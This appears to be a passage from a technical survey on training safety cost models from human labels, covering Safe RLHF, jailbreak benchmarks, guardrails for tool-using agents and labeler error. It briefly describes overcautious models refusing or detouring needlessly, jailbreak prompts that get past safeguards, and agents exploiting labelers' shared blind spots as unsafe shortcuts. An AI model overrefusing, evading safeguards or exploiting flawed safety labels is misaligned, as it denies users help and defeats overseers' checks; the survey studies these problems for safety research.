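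Working with people also revealed problems that don't appear with a script. In the 3D study, people spent 160 of their 170 hours exploring the arena and only ten labeling. Some contractors sat idle or moved in a straight line for much of a recording, and some reported mild motion sickness from delays in the interface.

These studies used far fewer labels than the simulated experiments. TraCeS had 100 human-labeled trajectories per training run, compared with thousands of scripted ones in its main tests. The 3D study had one contractor for each round of curves, and Cosner and colleagues refer only to "the user". A different person might have judged safety differently, and these experiments can't show how much that would have changed the agent's behavior.

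These studies also provide little evidence about the full CMDP approach with a learned cost. ReQueST combined reward and harm in one number, Low and colleagues turned the reward off, and Cosner and colleagues tuned an existing safety filter. The driving test by Gong and colleagues included a method that learned a reward and a separate cost from feedback, but that method produced fewer safe drives than PreSa.

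## Cost models in the training of language models

In the robot studies, people labeled several hundred clips or trajectories at most. For Safe RLHF, which brought learned costs to language models, 70 crowdworkers labeled about 95,000 pairs of text responses.

### A response as a trajectory with one score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the finished response is the trajectory. In the setup that Dai and colleagues use, the cost model scores a response y to a prompt x only when the last token, T, is in place:

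$$c_t = 0 \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad c_T = \hat C(x, y)$$

The reader receives the whole response, so people can judge it as a unit, and nobody needs to assign a cost to half a sentence. This removes most of the blame-assignment problem. PPO still has to determine which tokens to make less likely, using a second network that estimates the final score from the text so far. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each choice of words as a step in a CMDP with constraints learned from data.

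### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. Crowdworkers first marked each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations, self-harm, and child abuse. The workers then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

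Separate rankings help when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response declines, and another starts to explain, which follows the instruction better but is less safe. A single overall ranking would make each worker decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on such overall preferences, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

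The reward model is trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model is trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels, using the combined loss that places the threshold at zero. Both models start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca, with a new final layer that outputs one number.

PPO then trains the language model on a mixture of the two scores, which amounts to

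$$\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

The division keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier λ rises. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. With λ at 0.5, the answer scores 2.3 and the refusal 0.3. With λ at 4, the answer scores 0 and the refusal 2.2. If the model gives too many harmful answers, λ rises and refusals soon score higher. A further penalty on each token discourages the model from drifting far from where it was at the start of the round.

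Dai and colleagues ran the whole loop three times. In each round, the latest model wrote the responses that people labeled. From the second round on, researchers also red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.

| Round | Red-team prompts | Labeled pairs | Pairs with two unsafe responses | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
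|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31,335 | 44% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 464 | 30,523 | 21% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 636 | 33,300 | 6% | 85.9% |

The share of pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell partly because the model became safer and partly because the mix of prompts changed. The cost model's accuracy also fell after the first round. One likely reason is that a safer model's responses contain fewer blatant harms, and the remaining harms are harder to classify.

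### What Safe RLHF achieved

On the paper's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model from the third round. Dai and colleagues also had people compare the two models' answers directly and converted the results into Elo scores. Beaver-v3 gained 238 points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 268 and 245.

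The adjustable multiplier also did better than a fixed weighting of reward against cost. Of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, the extreme ones improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two goals better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

These scores are of historical interest, since Alpaca-7B was weak and poorly protected even in 2023. They also depend on how the model was tested. The project's crowdworkers both labeled the training data and judged the results, so any kind of harm they tended to overlook would be missing from both. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the project's own red-teaming, and every conversation was a single prompt and response.

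The cost model has stayed in use longer than the language models it trained. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) used Dai and colleagues' released model to measure harm, so the judgments of those 70 people still affect new experiments.

### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced both the cost model and the Lagrange multiplier. They argue that comparisons can outweigh a safe label, but their argument depends on assumptions that Dai and colleagues' published loss doesn't satisfy. A cost model trained only on safe/unsafe labels could still be better for other reasons.

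Their dataset has about 3,680 prompts with responses, 2,500 of them for training. A human expert wrote and labeled about 2,280. Language models such as GPT and DeepSeek generated another 650, and people reviewed and labeled every one. Another 550 came from the Safe RLHF data. The remaining 200 are jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Many examples use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as "hacking" in a lesson on computer security.

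The resulting cost model outputs a probability of harm. To compare it with Dai and colleagues' model, the researchers had a Safe RLHF language model answer 1,000 prompts. The new cost model approved 786 of the responses, and experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. Dai and colleagues' model approved only 94, and experts agreed that 86 were safe. About 91% of each model's approvals were therefore correct, but the older model rejected most of the safe responses. The 92% agreement with people that Pandit and colleagues emphasize covers only approved responses, so it doesn't measure how often either model wrongly rejects one.

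A second test covers both false positives and false negatives. Pandit and colleagues retrained their cost model on the Safe RLHF training data, then tested it and the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 held-out examples. Their model classified 97% correctly. The Safe RLHF model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but classified only 44 of the 466 safe ones as safe, for an accuracy of 58%.

That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues reported for a cost model trained on all three rounds. Either a misplaced cutoff or a real sensitivity to alarming words would produce this pattern of errors. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of absolute labels, because Pandit and colleagues built their cost model on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which had already received safety training, while Dai and colleagues started from a plain pretrained model.

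### What "certifiable" rests on

In place of the multiplier, Pandit and colleagues use a penalty with a fixed weight λ that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_{\hat c}(\pi) - d,\; 0\}$$

They prove that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. They argue that the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible reward. However, the proof assumes that rewards are nonnegative, while the theorem allows negative ones. The gap between the worst and best reward can then be $2R_{\max}$, so the excess can reach 2ε.

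Pandit and colleagues set λ to 20 in their training runs. With that value and rewards between −5 and 5, the corrected bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.5, which is half of the cost scale. They say that they choose λ by experiment and don't use $R_{\max}$, so the theorem motivates the penalty but provides no guarantee for the trained model.

For three further reasons, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained model is safe. It describes the exact optimum, which training a neural network may not find. It limits only the average cost over responses, as the paper acknowledges. And it applies to the learned cost, so it doesn't account for errors in what the cost model learned.

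The reported limit is unclear. Pandit and colleagues list d as −0.4 and −0.5, but their cost is never negative. If these values are the actual limits, the average cost always exceeds them and the penalty never switches off. If they follow Dai and colleagues in adding d to the average cost, the limit is 0.4 or 0.5, and a model could meet it even if 40% of its responses were certain to be unsafe.

A separate result, for choosing among finished responses, comes closer to a guarantee. The system draws several candidates, subtracts λ times any cost above the limit from each one's reward, and returns the candidate with the highest score. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the returned response can exceed it only by a bounded amount. This bound applies to single responses and doesn't require training to have found an optimum, but it still relies on the learned cost. With ten candidates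 for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

### Results on jailbreak prompts

The trained model did well in practice, regardless of what the theorem guarantees. Pandit and colleagues trained a language model with each combination of cost model and training objective, then tested the models on JailbreakBench, which has 200 prompts in ten categories of harm. Human evaluators judged the responses, and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, also classified them.

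| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, according to people | Safe and helpful, according to people | Safe, according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues' | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues' | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and making both helped more than the sum of the separate gains. Part of the advantage may come from the training examples, since the researchers wrote 200 of their prompts in the style of JailbreakBench. Failure rates also depend heavily on how strongly the prompts are designed to provoke harm, so Beaver-v3's 2.45% is best read alongside the Safe RLHF model's 43%.

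The lead was smaller on 1,172 broader prompts, where people preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting a tie as half a win.

With λ set to 30, every response ended up on the safe side of the learned cost, but many became less helpful. Fixing the penalty therefore means searching for λ by hand instead of adjusting a multiplier automatically.

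### A test before release

A model can meet a cost limit on its training prompts by luck and exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts before training. The finished model answers them, and the cost model scores the answers. The model passes if an upper confidence bound on its mean cost is within the limit:

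$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the m answers, s is the standard deviation of those costs, τ is the limit, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for an error probability δ of 10%. Suppose the average is −0.3, the standard deviation is 8 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.14 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, it is 0.73, so the procedure reports that it found no solution. Training uses a stricter version of the constraint to make a pass more likely.

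If the estimated mean is roughly normally distributed, the chance of releasing a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. This bound holds only while users send the same kinds of prompts as before. It would also fail if engineers kept retraining until a model passed on the same reserved prompts.

In 30 trials with δ at 10%, the procedure never released a model over the limit. This result would occur only about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, so the trials support the guarantee. In single runs with increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

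HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so the people who labeled the data did not set the limit that these tests enforce. The test can certify that a language model's mean cost is below −9, but nobody knows how safe a model with that mean cost is.

### Limits on the worst responses

A limit on the mean allows rare, severe harm if the other responses are mild enough. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, using a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses don't exceed, so Q(0.9) separates the worst tenth from the rest. The new model dominates the reference in safety if its Q is no higher at any q. RAD's constraint adds up the improvements:

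$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big]_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights treat every response alike, while putting weight only on the highest costs gives a limit related to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes.

Suppose nine of ten reference responses cost 0 and the tenth costs 20. A new model's responses cost −5 nine times and 40 once. The mean cost falls from 2 to −0.5, although the worst response costs twice as much. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 4.5, because the brackets keep the nine improvements and set the deterioration to zero. The new model therefore satisfies the constraint for a κ of 4. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the left-hand side is zero and the model fails.

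So the constraint alone doesn't enforce dominance. The guarantee of lower risk requires the deteriorations to vanish, which, according to the paper, typically happens near the end of training.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on human comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. The table shows the share of responses that the learned cost model scored as safe, then how GPT-4o-mini judged each version against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties. The cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe.

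| Weights in RAD | Safe, according to the learned cost | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| A single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Highest costs only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

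Two of the seven versions scored below Safe RLHF on the learned cost, and the single-quantile version varied by ten percentage points between training runs. The CVaR version behaved as intended, with a lower cost than Safe RLHF among the worst responses and a higher cost on average. The versions with power and exponential weights had the clearest leads on HarmBench.

In this table, a "safe" response is only one that scores better than the starting model's average. This is because RAD's cost model was also trained on comparisons alone, and the starting model's average cost was about zero, with 55% of its responses on the safe side. The problem affects RAD's constraint less than HC-RLHF's, because RAD's is relative to a reference model. But a rule about the worst responses needs a cost model that distinguishes severe harm from moderate harm, and Bradley-Terry training tends to cut off the long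 tail of high costs. Neither the learned cost nor GPT-4o-mini's pairwise verdicts measure how often the models caused severe harm.

### Agents that use tools

Blame assignment is again a problem when a language model acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An agent asked to free up disk space might list the files, check their sizes, delete some old logs and then delete the only backup. An "unsafe" label on the whole trajectory also covers the harmless steps.

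Researchers have met the same difficulties with language models as with robots. *DRAFT* (2026) trains a safety classifier from one label per trajectory and reports that the training signal barely reaches the few steps that matter, much as Chirra and colleagues found with their exact loss. Labeling individual steps is also difficult because, as *Agent MechSuits* (2026) points out, every step of a malicious task may contribute to the attack. Labeling only the final act understates the danger of the preparation, while labeling every step makes it hard to decide when to intervene. *Agent MechSuits* labels the steps that carry out the harm and tests separately whether its detector can predict later harmful steps.

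People have supplied some of the labels. For *WebGuard* (2025), human annotators sorted single actions on 193 websites into three levels of risk according to their consequences. Typing a review without submitting it counts as safe, for example, because the user can undo it at once. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the first hazardous step of each unsafe trajectory. Where existing labels were unreliable, GPT-5.1 proposed a step, two people reviewed it independently, and a further check settled disagreements. Both projects aim to build guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they take effect, rather than a cost for training the agent.

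Other systems get their labels from language models. GPT-5.5 produced all 75,180 labels in *JANUS* (2026), which stops each trajectory at key decisions to assess whether it is heading for harm, much as RCI predicts how a run will end. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the steps for *StepSafe* (2026), and *StepGuard* (2026) used language models to both create and label the trajectories. Both papers warn that a guardrail can inherit the labeling model's errors.

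When researchers train the agent itself, they mostly score whole trajectories automatically. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) cites the lack of correct labels for single steps as the reason, and uses a language model as the judge. *RUBAS* (2026) scores each trajectory against criteria written for that task. Both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and makes everything the agent wrote in the better attempts more likely. In effect, every step gets its trajectory's score, as in RLSF. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a program that checks for forbidden events after every action, but then labels the whole trajectory unsafe if any step triggered a hazard, which discards the information about which step was at fault.

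How far a language model can replace human labelers depends on the cases being labeled. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict as two human labelers on 96% of the trajectories where the two agreed. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched agreed human verdicts 85% of the time. People labeled 216 trajectories in the first study and 160 in the second, both times to check an automated judge rather than to train a cost model.

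As of late 2026, no published system appears to train a cost model on people's labels of a tool-using agent's whole trajectories and then keep the agent under a limit on that cost. *WebGuard*'s labels could provide a cost for each action, but some harm comes only from a sequence of actions. Opening a customer file or emailing a supplier may be harmless on its own, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the file.

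## Disagreement and error in human safety labels

Two people who watch the same laundry trip may label it differently because one made a slip, because one couldn't see the danger, or because they disagree about what is acceptable. A cost model trained on their labels treats all three as the same kind of noise.

### Why labelers disagree

A labeler who sees a wheel go over the top step may press "safe" by mistake. If the banister hides the wheel from the camera, "safe" is a sensible answer to what the video shows, but the label is still wrong. If the wheel passes two centimeters from the edge in plain view, two labelers can disagree without either making an error, because one may accept that distance while the other, whose toddler plays at the foot of the stairs, does not.

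Adding labelers mainly helps correct accidental mistakes, since everyone who watches the same video misses the same hidden hazards. When labelers really disagree about what is unsafe, their votes settle at a stable split, such as 60 to 40, and more votes only give a more precise estimate of it.

For text, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds unclear instructions as a cause of disagreement. A rule against "offensive language" doesn't tell labelers what to do with a slur quoted in a history lesson. Slips and misread tasks call for training and quality control, unclear rules need rewriting, and differences in values need a decision about whose view counts. Unclear rules and differences in values overlap, because anyone who turns "keep away from the stairs" into a distance has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

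Repeating some labels helps separate the causes of disagreement. Someone who changes their answer on a second viewing probably made a mistake the first time or found the case borderline. If answers change when the video shows another angle, the first angle hid something. Disagreement that remains after both checks is more likely to be a real difference of opinion.

Oesterling and colleagues infer the causes of disagreement from the labels. Their software records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text mentions. A simple model for each person then learns which concepts lead that person to answer "unsafe", and engineers can compare these models. The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80% accuracy. In human labels, the researchers found both misread instructions and differences in priorities between demographic groups.

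### How often labelers agree

In a test on responses from the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed on 66.53% of safety judgments and 69.00% of helpfulness judgments. Agreement fell to 61.65% when a single question combined the two. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate answers but less than 80% of the combined ones. Asking about safety separately therefore reduced disagreement, but crowdworkers still disagreed on about a third of safety judgments.

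To see what 66.53% implies, suppose that every question has one right answer and that each labeler finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 66.53% then corresponds to p = 0.79, or about one wrong answer in five. The true error rate could be higher if labelers tend to make the same mistakes, and some of the disagreement may reflect different values rather than error.

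Raw agreement can also look better than it is when unsafe cases are rare. Two people who each flagged 2% of trips at random would agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of labels for harmful social media posts about US elections, people agreed 91.34% of the time on whether a post was hate speech, but the average kappa was 0.32. For satire, agreement was 92.06% and kappa was 0.16.

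*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed data on safety labels. In the study, 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations, in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for the dataset, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters.

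Part of the disagreement may come from how Aroyo and colleagues combined the answers. Each rater answered 16 detailed questions, and a single "yes" was enough to label the conversation unsafe. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, they would flag about 28% of safe conversations.

### Differences between groups

Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of raters from several ethnic and age groups. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on a standard reliability measure. On two measures of how concentrated the answers were, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. The ranking depends on the measure, and the groups were small, with 13 multiracial and 25 white raters after the quality check.

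*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that demographics predicted the DICES ratings only weakly, and much less well than they predicted ratings of toxic comments. Group differences were clearer in other tasks. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher average scores than men for both harm to themselves and harm to others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, political ideology was strongly related to whether people labeled a post as speculation.

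The choice of labelers can move a cost model's safety threshold. A team that recruits only experienced robot operators may get a household robot with a looser threshold than a team that recruits parents, even if no labeler makes a mistake. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error.

### What majority voting discards

A majority vote gives the same label to a trip that 45 of 100 people call unsafe and a trip that nobody calls unsafe. Training on the share of "unsafe" votes would preserve the difference, because the cross-entropy loss for the first trip is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.45. This is the chance that a randomly chosen labeler would call the trip unsafe, which may differ from the chance of an accident.

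The majority can also differ from specialists. In DICES, the majority label conflicted with a trust-and-safety expert's on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. Independent slips can't explain a gap that large, because with about a hundred raters, even a slip rate of 30% would almost never produce a wrong majority. The raters must have interpreted the rules differently, missed the same problems or disagreed with the experts about what is acceptable. Since the experts also write the rating guidelines, their labels show what the policy requires, and a cost model trained on the majority would be much more lenient than that policy.

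### Extracting a shared safety rule from different people

People with different aims may still agree about danger. One member of a household might prefer fast laundry trips and another quiet ones, while neither wants the robot to fall. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover the shared part from ordinary comparisons, without asking anyone about safety. They assume that person z scores each step by

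$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $r_{\text{share}}$ is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward for one step, where L is the number of steps, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. On a 50-step trip with personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 100. Lin and Brown prove that a single model trained on unlimited comparisons from such a crowd also scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

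The same model learns personal tastes, especially those of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown prove that if one person's share of the comparisons exceeds a threshold, the model learns that person's ranking alone. The threshold can be as low as one half or close to one, depending on the trajectories. An agent that adds this model's score to a new task's reward then pursues that person's goals as well as avoiding danger.

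In the first stage of their alternative, a network sorts sets of comparisons by the taste they seem to express, and the agent learns a separate skill for each taste. In the second, a policy chooses which skill to use at each step to earn the new task's reward. Since every skill should avoid unsafe actions, a policy that switches between them should too.

The table compares the two approaches on six simulated tasks, first with equal amounts of data from each simulated user and then with ten times as much from one user as from each of the others. Reward is relative to an agent that had the true safety signal, and cost is relative to an agent that ignored safety.

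| Method | Equal data: reward; cost | One dominant user: reward; cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the learned score to the reward, averaged over ten weights | 1.07; 0.35 | 0.93; 0.45 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.94; 0.02 | 0.92; 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.92; 0.02 | 0.91; 0.04 |

Averaging over the weights makes the simpler method look worse than it can be. With a weight of one half and equal data, its cost was only 0.05, though its reward was 0.82. Still, a good weight is hard to choose without access to the true cost.

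The main weakness is the assumption that people share a safety rule. Programs supplied all the preferences, and each program included the same safety penalty. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people may not share one so neatly. If people agree on what counts as harm but tolerate different amounts, the only limit they all share is the most permissive one. With personal limits of 0, 5 and 25 steps over the edge, the shared limit is 25, which overrules the most cautious person. Switching between skills can exceed even that limit. If one skill has a cost of 1 on the first half of a trip and another has a cost of 1 on the second half, each alone meets a limit of 1, but a robot that switches from the first to the second at the halfway point has a cost of 2.

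### When most flags are wrong

Labeling mistakes do the most damage when unsafe behavior is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 segments are unsafe, and labelers miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. They would then flag 160 unsafe segments and 490 safe ones, so about 75% of the segments labeled unsafe would actually be safe.

| Segments | Flagged unsafe | Labeled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
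| Actually unsafe | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Actually safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Labelers flag 6.5% of the segments, more than three times the true rate, and only a quarter of the flags (160 of 650) are right. The labelers are nevertheless 94.7% accurate. A lazy labeler who called everything safe would be 98% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of safety labels. (These are errors about the segment itself. Copying a correct segment label to every step adds further wrong labels.)

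A majority vote among three independent labelers would cut the miss rate from 20% to 10.4% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.7%, so 72% of the flags would be right.

### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know how often labelers err, they can work backward from the flags to the true rate. Let q be the true share of unsafe segments, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. The share f that labelers flag is

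$$f = (1-m)\,q + a\,(1-q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{f-a}{1-m-a}$$

In the example, q = (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.02, as it should be.

The same correction works inside a cost model. Let p(s) be the model's probability that state s is unsafe. The probability that a labeler flags it is then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid s) = (1-m)\,p(s) + a\,\big(1-p(s)\big)$$

Training fits the predicted probability of a flag to the labels, and the agent uses p(s), the estimated probability that the state is unsafe. If labelers flag 5% of safe states and 80% of unsafe ones, a state flagged 5% of the time gets a p of 0, and a state flagged 80% of the time gets a p of 1. With unlimited labels and correct error rates, the best fit recovers the true p(s).

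The correction fails if m + a = 1, because labelers then flag safe and unsafe segments equally often, so the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can also change the estimate substantially. If engineers believe the false-alarm rate is 6% when it is 5%, the estimated q drops from 2% to 0.7%. If they believe it is 7%, the estimate is negative.

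Measuring the error rates takes careful labels. If experts review 1,000 random segments from several camera angles, about 20 will be unsafe, which leaves the miss rate uncertain by nine percentage points. The false-alarm rate will be off by about 0.7 points, which is enough to shift the corrected estimate of q by 0.9 points. Counting the experts' unsafe labels would estimate q to within about 0.4 points. The correction is therefore more useful for training a cost model on thousands of ordinary labels than for measuring how often the robot is unsafe.

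The formula fails most seriously when the error rate varies from place to place. Suppose a plant blocks the camera's view of the gap by the banister, so labelers miss every scrape there and flag it only by accident, 5% of the time. The formula subtracts those accidental flags and scores the gap as perfectly safe.

### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

A classifier usually calls a state unsafe if the probability exceeds 0.5, which is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let $L_{\text{miss}}$ be the harm from treating an unsafe state as safe and $L_{\text{false}}$ the loss from avoiding a safe one. If p is the probability that the state is unsafe, flagging it has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$, and not flagging it has an expected loss of $pL_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is better when

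$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a fall down the stairs is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 0.05.

The same rule can be used to combine several labels. With the error rates above, if only one of three independent labelers flags a segment, it has a 1.4% chance of being unsafe, which is below the cutoff. If two flag it, the chance is 52%. A majority vote is therefore right for these numbers, but if a miss were 70 times as bad as a false alarm, a single flag would be enough.

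Such a low cutoff makes the correction for false alarms essential. Labelers flag safe states 5% of the time, so an uncorrected model with enough data would predict a probability of 0.05 for them. That is just above the cutoff of 0.048, so the robot would treat every state as dangerous. After correction, the robot should avoid a state only if labelers flag it more than 8.6% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 8.6% from 5% takes about 200 labels for each kind of state, which is more than rarely visited states will have.

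Even if the probabilities are right, a robot just above the cutoff avoids about 20 harmless situations for each dangerous one. That ratio is intended, but many small detours can make a laundry robot useless. Avoided places also produce no new labels, so a state that the model wrongly flags tends to stay flagged. A CMDP can reduce this overcaution by using the probability itself as the cost. The robot may then enter a doubtful state occasionally, as long as its expected total cost stays within the limit.

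### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS by randomly flipping checkpoint labels during both pretraining and policy training, with 1,000 labeled runs per task. Each cell gives the reward, then the true cost, under the hidden limit of 25.

| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522; 16.3 | 2,607; 15.9 | 2,293; 24.4 | 2,346; 17.2 |
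| Hopper | 1,426; 18.0 | 1,344; 33.9 | 1,373; 27.3 | 1,310; 49.0 |
| AntRun | 494; 23.0 | 469; 21.0 | 364; 18.8 | 310; 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566; 21.4 | 544; 17.8 | 532; 11.7 | 457; 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit when up to 10% of labels are flipped. This holds for three of the four tasks, but Hopper's cost was 36% over the limit with only 5% flipped. At 20%, three of the four tasks exceeded the limit. Training also became less reliable. The standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 55.2 on Hopper and from 4.8 to 35.7 on CarRun, so some policies were far more dangerous than the averages indicate.

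The researchers expect noise to make TraCeS more cautious, because a less certain estimator makes its constraint stricter. With 10% noise, CarRun and AntRun followed this pattern, with lower costs and lower rewards, but Hopper did not.

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on the highway task with two kinds of wrong label. In one test, they moved each stop signal up to 15 steps earlier or later. In the other, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of runs, so that unsafe runs lost their stop signal and safe runs gained one at a random step. They trained three policies per method and evaluated each for 1,000 runs. Rewards stayed stable, and RCI's violation rate rose less than the rates of the method that left the cost on the final step and the method that used a classifier.

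Flipping each run's label with probability 0.2 changes which true violation rates satisfy the cost limit. If a policy's true violation rate is v, the expected share of runs with a stop signal becomes 0.8v + 0.2(1 − v), or 0.2 + 0.6v, so a policy with no violations would appear to have a cost of 0.2. RCI's equivalence theorem doesn't correct this error, because it preserves each run's total whether or not the label is correct.

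Random flips also reduced safety in Lin and Brown's experiments. Costs rose with the share of flipped comparisons while task rewards hardly changed, so monitoring task performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Why shared errors are harder

Gelo and colleagues flip labels at random, which is among the easier kinds of error to overcome. They call the flipped labels "adversarial", but an adversary would choose which ones to flip. Suppose a TraCeS run has a checkpoint every 20 steps and becomes unacceptable at step 500. About 25 labels should be "acceptable" and the next 25 "unacceptable". If a program flips 20% at random, about five on each side are wrong, but the rest still show that the violation happened near step 500. A person who failed to notice the violation would probably answer "acceptable" at all 25 later checkpoints.

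The same is true across labelers. Suppose 10% of unsafe segments contain a hazard that the camera doesn't show, and each labeler misses 11% of the rest. Each labeler then misses 20% of unsafe segments overall, as before. A majority vote of five labelers lowers the miss rate to 11%, but no number of labelers can bring it below 10%. Measuring agreement won't reveal the problem either, because everyone labels the segments with hidden hazards as safe.

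Shared errors are also easier for an agent to exploit. Random label flips are spread across all routes, so they don't make any particular one look safe. But if every labeler overlooks the scrapes in a gap by the banister, that gap becomes an attractive shortcut. The shifted stop signals don't test shared errors either, because they were moved earlier as often as later. Real stops may be mostly early if people expect harm, or mostly late if they need time to react.

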